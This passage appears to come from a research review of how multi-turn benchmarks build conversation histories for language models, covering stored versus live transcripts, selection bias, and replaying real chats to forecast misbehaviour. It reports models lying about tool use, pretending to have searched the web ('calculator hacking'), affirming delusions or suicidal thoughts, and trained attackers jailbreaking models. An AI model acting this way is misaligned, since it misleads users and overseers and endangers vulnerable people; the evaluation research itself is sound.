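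These striking effects come from cases selected because the two models disagreed. In these cases, any changed verdict counts as a move toward the other model's result, because a verdict is either a pass or a fail. The control reused the conversation behind the original verdict, so it doesn't measure how often a fresh live conversation would have changed the result. Some of the changes in the table may be due to this variation between conversations.

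Average scores can hide such changes. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 32.5% when models answered only the last turn of a prefilled conversation and 36.5% in live conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when averages are similar, taking all of a benchmark's histories from one model may make other models more likely to pass the cases that model passed and fail the ones it failed.

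*AMemGym* (2026) compared assistants' own histories with borrowed ones in a test of long-term memory. A simulated user mentions personal details that change over ten periods, and the assistant must answer questions using the current ones. The memory score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect memory. In the borrowed version, every assistant receives GPT-4.1's conversations with the user.

Eight language models ranked in nearly the same order with their own conversation histories as with GPT-4.1's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.9. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose score fell from .269 with its own history to .204 with GPT-4.1's, moving it from third place to fifth.

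The ranking changed more among ten ways of giving a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, a memory, such as saving notes outside the conversation and retrieving them later. The rank correlation was about 0.8, and the set-up that scored best with its own histories came fourth with the borrowed ones. A developer who relied on the borrowed histories would therefore have chosen a different set-up, although many of the scores differed by only a few hundredths, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. The paper suggests that what a memory system stores depends closely on its own conversations.

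Live tests don't guarantee a fair comparison between models either. If the simulated user volunteers a missing fact to one model but not to another, the two models have different tasks. TurnFlow's fixed rules are meant to prevent this by making the user respond in the same way to replies that have the same effect on the task.

### Selecting histories that certain models failed

The way evaluators select items can also disadvantage particular models. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept an item in MultiChallenge only if at least three of six models failed it. Before applying that rule, their software had already discarded any conversation that reached the maximum length without the planning model detecting a mistake by the assistant. The six models were o1-preview, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B.

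A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose seven equally good models each independently fail 30% of candidate items, and the evaluator keeps the items that at least three of the first six models fail. Those six models fail 55% of the kept items on average, while the seventh still fails only 30%, so the seventh wrongly appears much better.

This is an extreme case. If all the models failed the same items, the selection would make the benchmark harder without favouring any model. Some failures also result from bad luck in sampling, and the six models could pass those items on a fresh attempt. The remaining bias comes from lasting weaknesses that the six models have and others don't.

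Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is biased against the six models. In their automatic grading, GPT-4o averaged 12.9% across the four categories, below the 16.9% of Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model. This gap may reflect the bias, but it could also be chance, because the percentages correspond to only 30 and 39 passes out of 273 conversations. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also point out that the best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, still beat every open model they tested afterwards, so the selection didn't remove large differences.

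They also expect comparisons between future models and existing open models to be fair. Fairness is less certain for successors of the six, which may share some of their predecessors' weaknesses. Live tests can have the same problem, because an evaluator could select their tasks in the same way, but a stored transcript can also preserve the exact wording that made a particular model fail.

### Why stored tests age

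A stored test captures mistakes that models made when it was written, and newer models may no longer make them. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared stored test cases with conversations generated by interacting with the tested model. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write user messages by rewarding it whenever the tested model failed. One version wrote a single message and the other wrote two, and the tested model replied to each.

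They studied three tasks. Self-affirmation is the MT-Bench-101 task in which the user wrongly complains about a correct answer. In inference memory, from MultiChallenge, the model should respect preferences that the user mentioned earlier. In jailbreaking, the aim is to make the model produce harmful text, and the comparison didn't include a stored conversational benchmark. These are the failure rates for the other two tasks:

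| Tested model | Self-affirmation, stored | Self-affirmation, generated (one message / two) | Inference memory, stored | Inference memory, generated (one message / two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 20.6% | 58.0% / 35.6% | 40% | 16.2% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 46.1% / 51.6% | 40% | 18.7% / 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 51.6% / 42.0% | 35% | 15.3% / 20.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 35.2% / 43.8% | 5% | 10.8% / 13.2% |
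| Qwen3-32B | 1.4% | 18.3% / 20.6% | 5% | 11.8% / 16.2% |

On self-affirmation, the 73 stored cases produced almost no failures in the four newer models, but these models failed often when the messages targeted them. An evaluator with only the stored cases would have concluded that the weakness was gone. In jailbreaking, the generated conversations succeeded 77% of the time on average, counting the better version for each model. Messages from Qwen3-4B without the special training succeeded less than 7% of the time with every model.

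The results for inference memory are less favourable to generated tests. The stored cases exposed more failures than the generated tests in three of the five models, so not all the stored cases were outdated. However, there were only 20 stored cases, so the 5% failure rate for the two largest models represents one failure each.

Finding these failures took a few thousand queries to the tested model per task, while each stored case takes one query to run. Training the small model on recorded conversations, without rewarding it for finding failures, needed 10 to 100 times as much data as training it with that reward.

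Unlike failure rates on stored tests, those on generated tests show how often messages optimised to cause a failure succeed, which may be much more often than the model fails with ordinary users. The messages also tended to converge on one pattern. In self-affirmation, the small model learned to angrily accuse the tested model of having made a mistake. Because training produced different messages for each tested model, a lower failure rate could mean that the model was more robust or that the search was less successful. Generated tests can keep up with new models, but comparisons are less precise without shared items.

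Live benchmarks can also become outdated. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because its May 2024 version came out before τ-bench, so it couldn't have seen the tasks in training, but newer models may have seen them.

### Do stored and live versions rank models alike?

If stored and live versions of a test rank models in the same order, an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can use the cheaper version. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) checked this for programming in *ConvCodeWorld*. In their live test, a model writes a program and revises it in response to feedback over up to ten rounds. The feedback can include error messages, test results and comments from GPT-4o, which plays a novice or expert programmer.

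The stored version, ConvCodeBench, uses logs of CodeLlama-7B going through the same process. In each round, the tested model receives CodeLlama's latest program and the feedback on it, then writes a revision. The next round starts from CodeLlama's next program, so the tested model can't build on its own progress.

The rank correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, depending on the kind of feedback and the measure. Han and colleagues conclude that the stored version is a reliable substitute for the other when comparing models.

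The choice of logs affected this result. The researchers expected a weak model's logs to work best because they leave more problems unsolved, giving the tested models more chances to differ. After ten rounds of feedback, CodeLlama-7B had solved 55.2% of the problems, compared with 83.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 92.5% for GPT-4. As expected, logs from the two stronger models reproduced the live ranking less well. The researchers could use live results to confirm their choice of logs, but an evaluator who has only stored histories can't check whether they came from a suitable model.

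High correlations can also coexist with large changes at the top. This table shows the share of the 1,140 problems that models solved within ten rounds when they received the most detailed feedback:

| Model | Live | Rank of 16 | Stored logs | Rank of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 1 | 83.1% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8% | 2 | 84.0% | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 3 | 84.2% | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 87.2% | 4 | 78.7% | 7= |
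| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 5 | 84.7% | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 57.1% | 16 | 66.8% | 16 |

The rank correlation between the live and stored-log versions of this test is about 0.9 across all 16 models, because both versions separate strong models from weak ones. Among the five best models in the live version, the correlation is −0.4. GPT-4 leads GPT-4o by 6.3 points in the live version, which is too large a gap to be chance with this many problems, but GPT-4o leads by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points in the stored-log version. GPT-4 may have been especially good at improving its own programs over several rounds, which the stored-log version can't measure. On another measure, which rewards solving problems in fewer rounds, GPT-4o came first in both versions.

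Gold histories similarly put only one pair of the older question-answering systems in the wrong order, and those two were closely matched. A rank correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence of whether a benchmark can separate two leading ones, which is often what its users want to know.

Two related comparisons also give mixed results, although neither clearly isolates the effect of stored histories. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86 between ratings of individual replies and two measures of how whole conversations with a simulated user went. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, GPT-5-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 when the models received all the information about a patient at once, but worse than both when the models had to ask for it.

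A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the two versions give the same failure rates. If the stored version doubled every model's failure rate, the models would rank in the same order and the correlation would be exactly 1. In the table above, GPT-4 left 7.5% of the problems unsolved in the live test and 16.9% with the stored logs. For Qwen1.5-32B, the failure rate fell from 42.9% to 33.2%. Since the rate rises for one model and falls for another, no single correction factor can convert stored results into live ones.

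A company deciding whether a model fails rarely enough for release therefore needs live results, even if the stored version ranks models correctly. Some benchmarks provide both versions. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which tests software that chooses a model to answer each message, has one track with 3,996 recorded conversations and another in which a simulated user reacts to the replies.

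## What designs lie between a fixed transcript and a free conversation?

An evaluator can fix part of a conversation and let the rest vary. The fixed part may be the user's messages, the tested model's own history, the content of the prepared replies, or a real conversation up to its last reply. Each option keeps some of the control of a stored transcript and some of the realism of a live conversation.

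### A scripted user and a live assistant

With a fixed user script, as in Multi-IF and MT-Bench, every model receives the same user messages but writes its own replies. The evaluator doesn't need a user simulator.

The typical failure is a scripted message that doesn't fit the model's previous reply. Suppose the walking-holiday script comes from a conversation in which the assistant suggested taking a bus back to the car park. The user's next message is "Thanks for suggesting the bus. When does the last one leave?", but the tested model suggested a taxi. It can point out the mismatch, which is honest but may not count as an answer, or it can accept the thanks and perhaps invent a departure time. A low score at turn 8 may reflect this confusion rather than a failure to remember the metric units.

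Such mismatches are common even when the model has made no mistake. In the QuAC conversations that Li and colleagues checked, 44% of the invalid questions contained a reference that no longer pointed to anything. In about half of these cases, the model's previous answer was acceptable, but it was either a different correct answer to an open question or a shorter answer that left out the detail the next question was about. Another 39% of the invalid questions didn't fit the conversation for other reasons, such as mentioning something that had never come up.

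One repair is to rewrite the question. Li and colleagues' software does this when a "he" or "it" refers to something different after the model's answers than after the human ones. In a manual check, 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. In the bus example, the user thanks the model for something it didn't do. The software wouldn't help there, because it's clear what "the last one" refers to. An editor could change the message to "Is there a bus back to the car park, and when does the last one leave?", which makes sense after either suggestion.

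However, rewriting a question can change the test. Li and colleagues replaced invalid questions with versions that people had written to make sense on their own. For most pairs of systems, the results agreed less with human judgments than the results from the software's rewrites did. The human versions were usually longer and contained extra information.

Rewriting also can't reproduce what a real user would have asked instead. When people talked to the systems live, about a third of the questions they asked three of the four systems had no answer in the text, compared with a fifth in the original conversations. Li and colleagues explain that people find it harder to ask good follow-up questions when the answers are poor.

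The other fix is to simulate a user who reacts to the model's replies, as ToolSandbox (Lu et al.) does. If the model suggested a taxi, a simulated walker would thank it and ask about the fare. The user's messages then fit the conversation, but different models no longer receive the same messages, and every turn requires an extra call to the simulator.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, combines the two approaches. Every agent receives the same opening request, word for word. A simulator then writes up to ten more user messages. Their wording can vary, but the simulator follows rules for the task and a list of facts it may disclose.

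Results may still depend on the model that plays the user, so the test is worth repeating with another user model. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the user in ToolSandbox and also reports results with GPT-4.1.

### Storing each model's own history

An evaluator can also let the tested model hold a conversation once, save it just before the scored turn, and generate the scored reply many times. The history is then fixed, but the earlier replies in it are still the model's own. If turn 8 is scored, the history takes seven calls to produce, and each sample of the scored reply takes one more.

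Repeating only the last turn is cheap, but it doesn't show how the score would vary with other histories. Suppose a model passes 70% of the time, and half the variance comes from differences between tasks and histories and half from chance in the last reply. With H histories and R replies to each, the variance of the average score is 0.105/H + 0.105/(HR). An evaluator who can afford 800 calls then has these options:

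| Replies per history | Number of histories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 80 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 47 | 5.0 points |
| 33 | 20 | 7.4 points |

Sampling three replies per history is slightly better than sampling one, but sampling ten is worse because the budget then covers too few histories. The best number of replies is the square root of the product of two ratios: the cost of a history to the cost of a reply, which is 7 here, and the variance among replies to the same history to the variance among histories. That number is about 2.6 here, and it would be higher if the last reply varied more from run to run.

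Branching is more useful for measuring the effect of a change. The evaluator can continue the same history with and without a new system instruction, or with and without a change to one earlier reply. Because the two versions otherwise share a history, much of the variation between histories cancels out. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* uses stored histories this way, replacing a model's replies with "Acknowledged". Its main estimate weights the 30 pairings of model and task equally, so that pairings with more usable conversations don't dominate.

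The typical failure is an incomplete copy. If the evaluator saves only the visible text, the continuation may lack reasoning, tool results or file changes from the original run. When the developer updates the model, the stored history also becomes a prefilled one, written by the older version. And because each model has its own history, differences between models still include differences between their histories.

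### Making prepared replies more like the model's own

An evaluator who needs particular content in the history can keep that content and change only the style of the prepared replies. Another model rewrites each reply to match samples of the tested model's writing, and a checker confirms that the facts and recommendations are unchanged. This takes at least one rewriting call per reply for each tested model, and the tested models no longer receive exactly the same wording.

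There is some evidence that restyling a history makes it harder to recognise as inserted. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely to flag inserted text that imitated examples of its own responses. This fits the role of style in detection, but style hardly affected resistance, so restyling may hide the source of a reply without making the model treat it as its own.

Restyling that preserves a reply's meaning also preserves content that can reveal the reply was inserted. In 43.5% of its explanations for flagging an inserted earlier reply, Opus 4.5 cited experiences or preferences that it doesn't have, such as a taste for certain snacks.

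Preserving meaning is harder when details matter. Wang and colleagues only needed each text to keep the direction of its argument, and rephrasing lowered the share that passed this check by just 0.2% on average. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a study of how to add varied writing styles to datasets, needed certain passages to stay unchanged. It restyled existing assistant replies but reverted to the original for 35% of them because the new version had lost one of these passages.

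Writing new replies in the desired style matched that style better but could change the content. With a style instruction, 79.5% of new replies adopted the style, compared with 25.7% without one, but the share that passed a basic quality check fell from 82.2% to 77.4%. The styles belonged to invented personas, so these figures show how much restyling lowers quality, but not whether it brings a test score closer to the one from a live conversation.

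An evaluator can build a gold history in the tested model's own style, without imitating it, by sampling replies at each turn until one passes a check and adding that reply to the history. A model that is right 95% of the time needs an average of about 1.05 samples per turn, while one that is right 10% of the time needs ten. On some tasks, the model may never produce a correct reply. Dropping those tasks makes the benchmark easier by a different amount for each model.

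The way the evaluator selects replies also affects how often each history appears in the test. Suppose a model has two equally likely correct replies at turn 3, and its next reply is correct 90% of the time after one and 45% of the time after the other. Choosing correct replies turn by turn produces the two histories equally often, while generating whole conversations and keeping only the flawless ones produces the easier history twice as often as the other. Only the second method gives histories in the same proportions as when the model reaches turn 8 without an error on its own.

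No one seems to have published a test of whether selected replies close the gap between prefilled and model-generated scores, but they could help explain it. An evaluator could compare the model's scores after correct replies written by an editor, correct replies selected from the model's own, and the model's unselected replies. The first two scores would differ because of how the replies were written and what they recommended, and the last two mainly because of errors in the unselected replies.

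### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can cut off real conversations after a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. Everything before that reply is fixed. Each score takes one call to the new model, but the evaluator first has to obtain the conversations and remove personal information.

In a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Williams, Raymond and Carroll described the company's *production evaluations*, which replay transcripts from other models. In a larger follow-up in 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments.

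The researchers picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, GPT-5 graded the model's real replies in the same way, so the researchers could compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones.

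Across three releases, replay usually predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Thirteen rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave, correctly predicted 7.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. Here are two accurate forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two that pointed in the wrong direction, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

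| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.)

On the test the researchers had chosen in advance, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. Replay came closer than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, and in 3 of the other 9. The researchers fixed the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, so these weren't purely pre-release predictions.

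To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. GPT-5.4's own histories often gave inaccurate rates too, so the older model's histories were not the main problem. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking.

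This comparison is close to a direct test of prefilled against model-generated histories, and it includes the earlier reactions of real users. It suggests that using another model's history can matter less than copying the software faithfully. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a history from a very different model might cause larger errors. A factor of 2.5 is also large for an evaluator who needs an absolute rate.

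Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than standard evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests. But GPT-5.2 had continued its own histories in the replayed conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a model would detect a history written by another model.

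Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared real and simulated continuations. When the simulator had no extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to services.

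Outside researchers lack OpenAI's data, so the company also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) present this approach as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions.

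### Long histories of delusional beliefs

Rare dangers seldom appear in a random sample of conversations, so some researchers choose or create histories that already contain them. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same conversation with a user who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. One of the researchers had produced it by playing the user with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end of the 116 turns, the assistant had adopted the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

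The tested models answered worrying messages, for example about stopping psychiatric medication, with none of this history, 50 turns of it, or all of it. Human raters scored each reply for risky behaviour on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after the full history. Scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stayed low, and both models did more to protect the user as the history grew, for example by questioning his beliefs or directing him to outside help.

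*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave all five models the same history. The script adapted to the conversation only while the researchers were creating that history. The paper criticises the script as less controlled for this reason, but a more serious weakness is that there was only one history and normally one reply to each prompt. The researchers generated five more replies in each of only two cases. Claude's were consistent, while Grok 4.1 Fast affirmed suicidal thoughts in four and hedged in the fifth.

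The shared history also can't show how likely each model is to reach this point. Claude Opus 4.5 might have questioned the user's beliefs long before turn 116. Its good result shows how it responds when it takes over such a conversation, which could happen if a company switches models.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chatbot conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm. It selected 589 excerpts in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved harmfully or shown another behaviour of interest. The tested model wrote a new reply to each user message, but the next test went back to the original transcript.

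The selection exaggerates how much new models improve. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour 86.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 15.6%, a fall of 70.6 points. But when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%. From that baseline, GPT-5.4's improvement is 34.7 points, about half as large.

GPT-4o's rate probably fell on the second attempt because the researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were especially bad. Moore and colleagues also point out that the original product may have used instructions or memories that the test lacked. Either way, an evaluator who selects conversations because the old model failed in them should rerun that model before comparing it with a new one.

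### The user can't react to the new model

Replay tests a new model on conversations that an older model helped to shape. The older model's replies affect how often dangerous situations arise in the test, as well as how the new model responds to them. Suppose 1% of messages to the old model come from conversations in which it has encouraged a delusion, and the new model would respond badly to 20% of these messages and to no others. Replay predicts 200 bad replies per 100,000 messages. If the new model discourages delusions early on, so that only 0.2% of its messages come from such conversations, the actual rate is 40 per 100,000. If it encourages delusions more often than the old model did, the prediction is too low.

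In replay, the user also never answers the new reply. If the model asks a clarifying question or suggests seeing a doctor, replay can't show whether the user responds well, gets angry or leaves. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, so the missing response may matter little for the overall rates they measured. It matters more for delusions, where harm can build up through repeated exchanges. Moore and colleagues say they couldn't compare their results with live conversations because such an experiment was too difficult to design. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) instead uses simulated users, who can react to the new reply, though their reactions may not be realistic.

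### Choosing a design and reporting it

| Purpose | Suitable design | Calls to the tested model for turn 8 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how a model's own replies affect its later ones | Fixed user script | 8 | Messages that don't fit the replies |
| Measure the effect of one change, such as a new instruction | Stored own history | 7 once, then 1 per reply | An incomplete or outdated copy |
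| Separate the effect of errors from that of another writer | The model's own correct replies, compared with an editor's | 8 or more | Too few correct replies on hard tasks |
| Estimate how often a new version will misbehave | Random sample of real conversations | 1 | Changes in users or software |
| Test the response to a rare danger | Shared history that contains the danger | 1 | A situation the model might never reach |
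| Find out how users respond to the model | Reactive simulator or real people | 8 | Unrealistic or inconsistent users |

Readers can interpret a score from any of these designs only if they know how the history came about. *Before You Continue* (2026), a safety test of thirteen models, gives much of the necessary information in a few lines. Each model receives the full prepared history and writes only the last reply, once per test item, with the provider's default reasoning setting. A report on a long-dialogue evaluation should state:

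- **The author of each turn.** This includes the exact model version, any later edits, and whether the user's messages were a response to the tested model.
- **The selection rule.** If the evaluator kept conversations because certain models failed or succeeded in them, the report should name those models.
- **The treatment of hidden reasoning.** Readers need to know whether reasoning and tool results from earlier turns stayed in the context, and how much reasoning the model could do before the scored reply.
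- **The number of regenerated runs.** The report should give the number of histories and the number of replies per history separately, because a hundred replies to one history say little about any other.
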